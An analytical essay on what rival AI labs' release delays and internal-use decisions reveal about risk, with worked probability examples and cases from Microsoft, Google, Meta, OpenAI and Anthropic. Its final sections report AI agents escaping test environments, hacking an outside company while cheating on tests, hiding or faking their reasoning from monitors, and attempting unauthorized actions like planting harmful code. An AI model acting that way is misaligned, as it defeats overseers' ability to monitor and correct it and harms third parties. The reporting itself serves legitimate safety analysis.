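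In their later review, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Montgomery and Lieberman (1998) recommend linking this evidence to research on companies' resources, meaning assets that competitors can't easily copy. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can probably release late without much harm, because it can sell them its version when it's ready. So a rival's other businesses are a clue to whether it is waiting for commercial reasons.

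### Microsoft as a "very tight second"

By April 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and owned a great many Nvidia chips, but it wasn't using them to build state-of-the-art models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told CNBC in an interview reproduced in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* that the company's strategy was "to really play a very tight second." He said that staying three to six months behind the leaders made models cheaper to build and let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses, while building the best model first would be very expensive and would duplicate OpenAI's work.

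Microsoft's products fitted this description. OpenAI introduced a model that reasons before it answers in September 2024, and Microsoft added a similar feature to Copilot a few weeks later. On the day of the interview, Suleyman announced that Copilot would remember facts about its regular users, which ChatGPT could already do.

An outsider could tell that Microsoft didn't consider frontier models too dangerous to use, because it was putting OpenAI's latest ones into Bing, Windows and other products. It might still have worried about more companies training such models, but Suleyman's reasons for waiting were financial.

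Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was another reason for staying behind. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The deal had also capped the size of the models that Microsoft could train. In an interview with Fortune that November, Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bar on AGI was to last until 2030, and adds that Microsoft was struggling to replicate OpenAI's models.

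So Microsoft may have stayed behind to save money, because of the contract, or because it couldn't do better, and more than one of these could be true. But a company that has signed away the right to lead has an incentive to describe following as a strategy. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume a business explanation is complete just because it is plausible and unflattering.

### What Microsoft did once it was free to compete

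The terms Microsoft (2025) announced on October 28, 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its computing power would be limited, but the limit was well above what the leading models of the time required. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a new superintelligence team. By the following April he was saying, "We must deliver the absolute frontier," and aiming for state-of-the-art models by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

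Microsoft still had a financial reason to wait. The new agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so it could have kept using them instead of paying to build its own. Its quick change of course suggests that the contract had held it back more than the wish to save money. But relations between the two companies were also getting worse, which weakens this inference, because Microsoft had more reason to build its own models if it couldn't count on OpenAI. The Decoder reports that in a later renegotiation, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider.

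Microsoft then made fast progress. In June, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced seven in-house models, including its first reasoning model, which it rated as comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 on a difficult coding test. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft was moving some app features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. By October, Microsoft had pretrained a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia processors in 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

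Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and needed a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) ("Microsoft AI chief: in-house MAI-Base-2 beats OpenAI's equivalent on a quarter of the compute") reports that he based the comparison on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. If he is right, the saving fits Montgomery and Lieberman's first two advantages, since Microsoft spent less than the pioneer and knew a lot about the pioneer's work.

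But GPT-5.6 had been on public sale since July, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. A year after Microsoft stopped aiming to be second, it was still a few months behind. An outsider could not have told from the release dates of Microsoft's models alone whether the company was following by choice, obeying a contract or trying as hard as it could to catch up.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that Suleyman has also promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us." He may well mean it, but that worry doesn't explain why Microsoft stayed behind the frontier in early 2025, because a year later it had decided to build frontier models even though they were more capable by then.

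### Followers that need a leader

Some followers depend on the leader even more than Microsoft did. Semafor writes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have created free versions of the leading American models through distillation, which Suleyman refuses to allow at Microsoft. That oversimplifies DeepSeek's approach, which also includes expensive pretraining of its own. Le Monde Informatique reports Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base took 4.2 to 12.3 times as much computation as MAI-Base-2 would need to perform equally well.

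Still, a company that relies on distillation needs access to the stronger model's answers. If the leader withholds its model, the follower has nothing to copy, so both hold back because of the leader's decision.

In the pivotal case, any fast follower waits for another company to go first, whatever its own tests show. We can therefore learn no more about risk from its restraint than from that of a company with no model.

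A follower's restraint becomes informative once a competitor has released a similar product and customers are paying for it. At that point, a follower with a finished model loses money by waiting, so if it still holds back, something other than uncertainty about the market is probably stopping it.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had chatbots well before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not release either to the general public at the time, and it later held back its image generators too. In August 2022 it began letting a limited number of people try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google's employees soon asked executives at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity.

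Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google was moving more conservatively because it faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information than a small startup did, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Dean accepted that chatbots met a real need, as 9to5Google (2022) notes, but immediately turned to their problems. Gizmodo Australia adds that he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, feared that a chatbot's mistakes would taint the company's other products.

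James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, had a different emphasis. He told a Fortune conference on December 5 that such technologies carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022). Dean and Manyika could both have been right about Google's motives, since a false answer to a medical question can hurt both the person who asked and the company that answered.

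Google's next moves suggest that reputation and competition mattered more. It announced Bard on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Google had not solved the problem Dean described. Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its launch advertisement, and when people noticed, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

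The competitive situation had changed far more than the technology. Millions of people had shown that they would use a chatbot that made mistakes, so releasing one had become less embarrassing for Google. Some in the industry were also predicting that chatbots would replace search engines, which made not having one more dangerous for Google's main business.

Google had paid for its own research years earlier, so unlike a typical fast follower, it saved little by imitating others. But it still had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from the search results where Google sells advertisements. This may be an example of the inertia that Montgomery and Lieberman describe, in which a successful company is slow to adopt a technology that threatens its existing business.

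### Meta's withdrawal of Galactica

Meta had just learned how quickly the public could turn against a large company's language model. On November 15, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, it released Galactica, a model for scientists trained on 48 million scientific articles and other texts. Critics showed that it could produce authoritative-sounding papers full of nonsense, and Meta took down the public demo after three days (Slashdot, *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*).

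The Galactica team said that it had paused the demo but that its models remained available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, kept defending Galactica after the demo was paused and didn't accept that the models were dangerous. Meta therefore seems to have paused the demo in response to the criticism.

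ChatGPT also invented facts and references, but OpenAI kept it online. The comparison is imperfect because Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where a false reference does more damage than in casual conversation. But OpenAI was also a much smaller company with no search engine or social network to protect.

### Why companies with more to lose hold back more

Two companies can make the same estimate of danger and still decide differently. Suppose that releasing a chatbot would earn either of them an amount *B*, and that there is a probability *p* of a scandal that costs the company *L*. If the company cares only about its own finances, it should release the chatbot when

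*p* < *B* / *L*.

Suppose *B* is $1 billion for each of two companies. A start-up with one product might lose $5 billion in a scandal, so it will accept up to a 20% chance of one. An established company that sells many products under the same name might lose $50 billion, so it will accept only up to 2%. If both think the chance is 5%, the start-up releases its chatbot and the established company doesn't.

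The formula also shows how a company could end its restraint without becoming less worried. Suppose the start-up's chatbot is a success. The established company could now lose customers without one of its own, so releasing a chatbot is worth $4 billion. The public has also become used to chatbots' mistakes, so a scandal would cost the company only $20 billion. Its threshold rises from 2% to 20%, and it releases the chatbot even though it still puts the probability of a scandal at 5%. Something like this probably happened at Google.

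A competitor should therefore interpret the two companies' decisions differently. Suppose their tests estimate the probability of a scandal at below 2% for 40% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. Suppose also that the estimate is above 20% for 10% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones. The original thresholds then give the following likelihood ratios.

| What the competitor sees | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
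|---|---|---|---|
| The established company holds back | 60% | 95% | 1.6 |
| The start-up holds back | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The established company releases | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| The start-up releases | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |

The established company's restraint is weak evidence of danger because the company would hold back most safe models too. If all four rivals in the five-lab example were like this, the optimist's confidence would fall from 75% to 32%. If they cared only about whether the step was good, it would fall to 4%. But when such a company is the first to release something, its decision is strong evidence that the model is safe. A release is no longer strong evidence once a competitor's success has raised the company's threshold, so Bard's launch revealed much less about the safety of chatbots than a launch in 2021 would have.

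### What the date of a release reveals

Each motive for waiting predicts a different end to the wait.

| Reason for waiting | What should end the wait |
|---|---|
| To follow cheaply | A competitor's product sells |
| To protect a reputation | A competitor releases something similar and gets through the criticism |
| Danger | Better safeguards, or new evidence that the risk is lower |

A competitor's sales don't make a company's own model safer. So if the company releases its model soon after a competitor succeeds, and can't point to new safeguards or test results, it probably wasn't waiting out of concern about danger. If it keeps withholding the model and losing customers long after demand is clear and criticism has faded, such concern becomes a more likely explanation.

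Suppose an outsider initially considers the three reasons equally likely. Suppose also that a follower has a 60% chance of releasing its model within four months of a competitor's success, a company protecting its reputation has a 50% chance, and a company worried about danger has a 10% chance. If the company releases its model in that time, the probability that it was worried about danger falls from 33% to 8%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 50%.

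A worried company could still have a good reason to release a model after a competitor does. The competitor's release may have provided evidence about the risk, for instance if millions of people used the model and little went wrong. The company may also think its own release will add little harm once a similar model is public, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's conditional safety policy. In either case, its restraint would have been sincere even though a competitor ended it, and the company should be able to explain what it learned or why its release now adds little risk.

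The larger difficulty for the lone optimist is that the test works only after somebody has gone first. In the pivotal case every rival is still waiting, so the optimist has to rely on their past behavior. Because of how Google behaved in 2022 and 2023, the optimist would have reason to suspect that it was protecting its reputation the next time it withheld a chatbot. But a company's motives can change quickly. Microsoft said in April 2025 that it would follow, and anyone who still expected that in April 2026 would have been wrong.

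### Labs that wait to avoid starting a race

A lab may release its model after a competitor because it is a fast follower or because it held back to avoid speeding up a race. Anthropic said it held Claude back for the second reason.

A follower's restraint gives the optimist no reason to hesitate, but restraint by a lab that fears a race is a warning about how competitors will react if the optimist goes first. That warning could be correct even if the optimist's own model is safe to use.

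Some evidence can help distinguish a lab that waits because it fears a race from a company that waits to copy rivals cheaply, though none of it is decisive. The lab may have had a model ready for months, whereas the company doesn't usually finish its own version first. But Google also had chatbots ready, so an early model is evidence against cheap imitation without ruling out concern for reputation.

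A lab that fears a race would probably avoid publishing work that shows competitors what is possible. Google published descriptions of both Meena and LaMDA, which makes it less likely that fear of a race was its main reason for withholding the models.

The best test of why a company waited is what it does once it has the best model in an existing market. A company that was waiting to see whether people would pay has no reason to wait again, because it already knows they will. But one that fears a race should still hesitate, since a much better model could speed up its competitors just as the first model did.

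### What fear of a scandal can reveal

Restraint motivated by reputation can still be evidence of risk, because scandals often follow real harms or mistakes. A company that expects a scandal has usually noticed something that could cause one. Dean worried that chatbots gave people false information, and they did. A competitor that inferred from Google's restraint in 2022 that chatbots were unreliable would have been right.

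A company protecting its reputation pays most attention to failures the public will notice and blame on it. These aren't always the most harmful ones. A chatbot that insults a customer can cause a scandal while doing little harm, and a model that makes many criminals slightly more effective may do a lot of harm without anyone tracing it to the developer.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, as much as the company would earn, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it does better financially by releasing the model. A 5% chance of an embarrassment that costs the company $50 billion would stop the release, because the expected loss would be $2.5 billion.

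When a rival holds back to protect its reputation, the more optimistic lab has good reason to check its own model for failures that would attract bad publicity. But that restraint is much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

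## Which danger was the company worried about?

Even when a company holds back because it sincerely thinks a step is dangerous, a competitor may learn little from this about a different danger. Between 2022 and 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all withheld or restricted models that generate images, speech or video, mostly because of concerns about misuse, such as fraud and impersonation. A lab would be badly misled if it counted these decisions as four warnings that its next model might act against its developers' intentions.

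### Google's reasons for withholding Imagen

In May 2022, Google researchers described Imagen, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Human raters preferred its pictures to those from the public version of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but Google released neither the code nor a demo.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) gives several reasons for not releasing Imagen. People could use such a model for harassment or misinformation. Some of its training data came from a collection of web images in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. And it was worse at drawing people. Raters judged its pictures more realistic than real photographs about 39% of the time overall, but 44% of the time when the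 pictures had no people in them.

A competitor would have needed to consider each of these reasons separately. If it had trained on cleaner data, it could mostly have disregarded the second. Misinformation was a problem for any good image generator, and a competitor whose model drew people better than Imagen had more reason to worry about it than Google did. OpenAI had already handled a similar concern differently, by releasing a smaller version of an earlier image model, trained on filtered data, to guard against misuse (*GLIDE*, 2021). None of these concerns involved a model escaping its developers' control.

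### Models that copy a voice or a face

The next models to be withheld could imitate particular people.

| Model | What it could do | What the company withheld | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Voicebox, June 2023 | Copy a voice from two seconds of audio | The model and its code | Meta described a related model, Audiobox, that December |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | Copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio | Voice copying, except for a few partners | Broader access for approved customers in December 2025 |
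| Microsoft's VASA-1, April 2024 | Animate a face from one photo and a sound recording | Any demo, product or further technical details | Preset, stylized faces in Copilot in 2025 |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Copy a voice from three seconds of audio | The model | Microsoft openly released another speech model, VibeVoice, in 2025 |
| Microsoft's VibeVoice, August 2025 | Generate 90 minutes of conversation in up to four voices | Nothing at first, then the speech code after 11 days | A real-time version with ready-made voices in December 2025 |

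Meta gave the vaguest explanation for withholding Voicebox, citing "potential risks of misuse" but, as The Independent noted, no specific harms. Meta had recently succeeded with its openly shared LLaMA language models, and The Stack pointed out that the decision went against Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Another article in The Stack reported that Meta was waiting until people could detect synthetic speech more easily.

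Microsoft was more specific, naming impersonation as the risk from VASA-1, according to Biometric Update. It said it would release nothing "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly." In *VASA-1*, Xu, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that the model ran on a desktop computer with a single graphics card and began producing video after 170 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live call. They had also trained a detector that told its videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. But if one video in a hundred were fake and the detector misclassified real and fake videos at the same rate, about 69% of the videos it flagged would be genuine.

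OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the potential for misuse, especially in an election year. It also urged banks to stop verifying customers' identities by voice. This advice makes OpenAI's concern unusually easy to identify, because it would protect people from copied voices made with any company's software.

### What the companies released anyway

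A company's other decisions can show which danger it has in mind. OpenAI withheld voice copying but sold other uses of the same model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), Voice Engine had powered ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and a service for developers since November 2023. The service offered six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording by a professional actor. OpenAI evidently thought the model was safe to use as long as customers couldn't choose whose voice it copied.

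Microsoft later did something similar with faces. In 2025, it let some users of its Copilot assistant talk to animated portraits. *Microsoft Copilot tests portraits using VASA-1 AI* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the portraits run on VASA-1. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* says users could choose from 40 faces, all deliberately unrealistic. Users therefore got the animation but couldn't use it to impersonate someone from a photo.

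The companies also published a good deal about how their models worked. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes Microsoft's method in detail, including the training data (50,000 hours of freely available audiobooks) and the hardware (16 several-year-old Nvidia processors). Listeners rated its speech about as natural as real recordings. On one of the two test sets, a version trained on only 10,000 hours did almost as well. A capable team elsewhere could probably have built something similar, so withholding the model mainly hindered people who could use a finished tool but couldn't make one. That precaution makes sense if the worry was ordinary fraudsters, but it would be strange if the technology was dangerous in any developer's hands.

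### How much one danger reveals about another

The example of the five labs can show what happens when a competitor confuses two dangers. Suppose the fifth lab wants to know whether a step risks loss of control, and its own evidence makes it 75% confident that the step does not. Its four rivals have all held back, but only because of their tests for fraud, each of which is right 75% of the time.

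What the lab can learn depends on how closely the two dangers are related. Let *q* be the chance that a step with a risk of loss of control also has a serious risk of fraud, and let 1 − *q* be the chance of a serious fraud risk when there is no risk of loss of control. The combined likelihood ratio of the rivals' restraint is then

[*q* × 0.75^4 + (1 − *q*) × 0.25^4] / [(1 − *q*) × 0.75^4 + *q* × 0.25^4].

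| How closely the dangers are related (*q*) | Combined likelihood ratio | Lab's confidence that there is no risk of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unrelated) | 1 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 15.4 | 16% |
| 1 (always occur together) | 81 | 4% |

More rivals wouldn't help much. The ratio can never exceed *q*/(1 − *q*), so at *q* = 0.6 even a hundred cautious rivals could not raise it above 1.5. They would make the lab almost certain about the risk of fraud, but that risk is only loosely related to what the lab wants to know.

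For voice copying, *q* is probably close to 0.5. The openly released version of VibeVoice has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on consumer hardware, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*. A model like that can help a criminal imitate someone's daughter on the phone, but it can't plan or pursue goals of its own. The two dangers may be more closely related in a general-purpose model, because the skills that make it useful to a criminal could also make it harder to control.

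### Whether withholding these models cost anything

If a company gave up nothing by holding back a model, its restraint is weak evidence that it was worried even about fraud. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and says the company has no plans to put it in a product. If Microsoft had never intended to sell it, the company lost no sales by withholding it, and the researchers could still publish their results. The same may be true of Voicebox and VASA-1, which also came from research teams. Meta departed from its usual openness, however, so its decision is somewhat better evidence than Microsoft's.

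Voice Engine is the strongest case. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name just over a week before announcing the model. Start-ups were already selling voice copying, so OpenAI had a finished model, an apparent plan to sell it, and evidence that customers would pay. More than a year later, BGR observed that OpenAI still hadn't released the tool. OpenAI gave up whatever customers would have paid for voices of their own, but the sacrifice was limited because it kept earning money from the preset voices.

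The way OpenAI ended the wait also suggests that it was worried about danger. In March 2024, it said that any wide release should include a way to verify that the original speaker had agreed. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access in December 2025 but limited it to "eligible customers" for safety. By October 2026, OpenAI's developer instructions also required customers to upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, in a voice that matched the sample. A company that was only waiting to see whether voice copying would sell had no reason to wait this long. Fear of an election-year scandal could explain the March 2024 decision, but it doesn't explain as well why the wait continued into the year after the election.

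### How good the companies' judgments were

Voice copying, the danger the companies were worried about, had already caused harm when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in 2024, thousands of voters received calls from an AI imitation of President Biden. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February.

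It is harder to say whether one more tool would have made things much worse, because fraudsters who could not get Microsoft's models had alternatives, if not always equally good ones. Digital Trends compared VALL-E 2 with products from Google and the start-up ElevenLabs. ETCentric's *Microsoft's VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time* lists face-animation tools from Nvidia, Runway and Pika, though it cites a view that VASA-1 was much more realistic.

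Microsoft's open release of VibeVoice on August 25, 2025 is a better test. PYMNTS reports that the model came with an audible disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a ban on impersonation. On September 5, Microsoft removed the speech code because it found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent," according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Other people had already copied the code, and in May 2026 Microsoft's page still linked to the model's weights. A later real-time version comes with fixed voices "to mitigate deepfake risks," and anyone who wants a different voice has to ask the company (Microsoft, 2025).

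This supports Microsoft's earlier caution about VALL-E 2, since a comparable release led to misuse in less than two weeks despite several safeguards. But Microsoft didn't disclose how many people had misused VibeVoice or whether anyone was hurt. A fuller check would need data on how many frauds involve a copied voice and which tools the criminals used. Figures for impersonation fraud as a whole aren't enough, because criminals also pose as other people by email and text message.

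If nobody is ever defrauded with Voicebox, outsiders won't know whether Meta was too cautious until someone else releases a similar model with similar safeguards.

A company that judges fraud well may still be bad at judging the risk of a catastrophe. Fraud is common, so a company can make a mistake, notice it within days and do better next time, as Microsoft tried to do with VibeVoice. Companies get far less practice at judging the risk of loss of control, and a serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

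### What a review process reveals

The companies in these cases had people whose job included looking for problems before a launch, which is relevant to other dangers too. *Voicebox* (2023) thanks colleagues in its acknowledgments for their reviews and for discussing "responsible AI studies." Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how the company decides whether to release AI models, and describes a separate program for sensitive uses. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers or the researchers decided to withhold VALL-E 2, and whatever review VibeVoice received did not prevent its launch.

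A company that can stop a launch over fraud could presumably stop one over something worse, so its releases are better evidence of safety than those of a company that never stops any. Suppose its reviewers would block 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A release then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, meaning that a safe model is four times as likely to be released as a dangerous one. But this holds only for dangers that the reviewers test for. If they check a model for impersonation but not for loss of control, its release has a ratio of about 1 for loss of control, however strict they are about impersonation.

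### Matching the rival's worry to the step

Before a lab counts a rival's restraint as evidence, it can ask who or what the rival expected to cause the harm. If the rival was worried about a criminal using the model, its restraint is relevant to releasing a similar model and much less relevant to training one. If it was worried about the model itself, keeping the model from the public may not be enough to prevent harm, and the restraint may be a reason not to train or use a similar model at all.

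When a rival hasn't explained itself, what it withholds is a clue.

| What the rival withholds | What it is probably worried about | The decision for which this is most relevant |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of a model it sells | Misuse of that feature | Whether to offer the same feature |
| The weights of a model it sells | Misuse that it couldn't monitor or stop | Whether to publish weights |
| A model from everyone except selected users | Misuse by people it can't vet | Whether to make a general release |
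| Training a model, or using it internally | Loss of control or theft | Whether to train or use a similar model |

These are only likely explanations. A company can also keep a model's weights private to protect its sales, for example.

The lab should then compare how bad each harm would be. Misuse can be as serious a danger as loss of control, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe. Even the hacking that Anthropic cited when it withheld Mythos Preview could do far more damage than a faked phone call. But companies have reason to worry about modest harms more often than about enormous ones. If a rival withholds 19 models over narrow misuse for every one it withholds over a possible catastrophe, an unexplained withholding has only a 5% chance of being about a catastrophe.

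When the dangers match, even old decisions by other companies can be useful. Before Microsoft released VibeVoice, Meta had withheld Voicebox and OpenAI was still restricting voice copying, both over concerns about misuse, and Microsoft's own researchers had withheld VALL-E 2. Suppose Microsoft was 75% confident that an open release would be good, and that each of these three decisions had a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the figure for a rival that has another motive half the time. If the decisions were independent, Microsoft's confidence should have fallen to about 52%. Start-ups were already selling voice copying, which was a reason for more confidence. But they could cut off a customer who misused it, while Microsoft couldn't take back a model that people had downloaded.

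## Did the restraint apply inside the company too?

A company can keep a model from the public and still use it every day. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company had no plans to release it, but staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

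A company's rules for how its own staff use a model help show which danger it has in mind. Withholding the model from the public does little to contain the model itself, which still has access to the company's code and computers.

| Outside the company | Inside the company | What the company probably believes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Heavy use | Outsiders would misuse the model, or it is worth more as a private advantage |
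| Withheld | Restricted use | The model itself might do harm |
| Nothing to release yet | Training paused | The model might do harm even during training, or thieves might steal it |
| Released | Heavy use | The risk is acceptable in both places |

Suppose an outsider thinks a rival withheld a model because it feared misuse, feared loss of control, or wanted to keep an advantage, and considers the three reasons equally likely. Suppose also that the chance of the rival restricting its own use of the model is 10% if it feared misuse, 60% if it feared loss of control, and 5% if it wanted an advantage. If the outsider learns that the rival restricts internal use, the chance that the rival feared loss of control rises from 33% to 80%. If the outsider learns that the rival uses the model freely, that chance falls to 18%.

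Model 2 belongs in the top row of the table, though Anthropic's explanation was more mundane than either belief listed there. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The August report also describes a Model 1, which Anthropic didn't expect to use widely even inside the company. Mowshowitz says this model is broadly similar to Mythos. Anthropic's staff probably didn't need Model 1 because they already had Mythos, but an outsider who knew only that they made little use of it might think they were afraid of it.

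OpenAI's two-week training halt in 2026 is a better example of fear of losing control. One of OpenAI's agents had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Withholding the agent from customers would not have prevented the hack. According to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, the halt covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

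### When the step itself is internal

Rivals' internal use of their models matters most to a competitor considering an internal step. Suppose the fifth lab in our example is deciding whether to let a new model do much of its AI research, and all four rivals have withheld similar models from the public. If the lab counts this as four warnings, its confidence that the step is good falls from 75% to 4%. But if all four rivals already use their models for research, they have taken the step the lab is considering, and the naive calculation would raise its confidence to over 99%.

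That figure is too high, because competition pushes labs to use their best models whatever their tests show. Suppose this pressure would make each rival go ahead 80% of the time regardless of its evidence. The likelihood ratio of one rival's internal use is then

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.89,

and four such rivals raise the lab's confidence only to 82%.

A rival that resisted the same pressure would provide much stronger evidence. In this example, only a rival with unfavorable test results, which are occasionally wrong, would hold back, so its restraint has the full likelihood ratio of 3. One such rival would lower the lab's confidence from 75% to 50%. Many of the other motives for withholding a release, such as fear of a scandal or a regulator's demands about customers' data, give a company little reason to stop using the model itself. Internal restraint is therefore usually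 stronger evidence of danger than a withheld release, if outsiders can find out about it.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, provides some of the most direct evidence so far of what people inside the companies believe. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released.

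The employees were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only internally, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

Mills's sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around their own safeguards. Researchers have long caught this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

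These are mostly fears of loss of control, so keeping the models internal would be an odd way to address them. It would stop criminals from using a model against the public, but the company would still be running it. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

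Mills's sources are anonymous, and she doesn't say how many employees "many" means. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The people who decide whether to release a model may see the risks differently, since several employees told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. A competitor could reasonably conclude that some well-informed people at both companies were alarmed, but not that alarm was why either company had withheld a particular model.

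A company may also use a model internally despite fearing loss of control. It may think its own engineers can supervise the model more closely than customers would, want the model's help with safety research, or be unwilling to fall behind. In August, when OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, an analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone didn't pause internally, it would most likely reach AGI first. Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

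### Why internal use can be dangerous

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but that a powerful AI model can do serious harm before it has any customers. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

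METR also pointed out that these dangers don't all end when a company stops using the model, because somebody can still steal the trained weights. A company worried mainly about theft therefore has reason to delay training until its security is good enough.

Three months later, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them, which makes internal use a key source of benefits and risks. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why the same model can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

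Anthropic's safety policy has treated general release and internal use differently for years. The October 2024 version required a model's safeguards to withstand intensive attempts to break them before general release, but for internal use it required access controls and monitoring. This difference is reasonable if the danger is misuse, because a company knows its employees and can watch them, but it is harder to justify if the danger comes from the model itself. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that sabotage by misaligned AI is for now most likely to be a concern at major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety.

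By then, real incidents supported METR's warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also breached the company's own systems during testing, and that researchers later found that agents had built a message board. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped test environments too. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests. The models tried, for example, to set up false identities online and to slip harmful code into open-source software. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

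### How far insiders are ahead of the public

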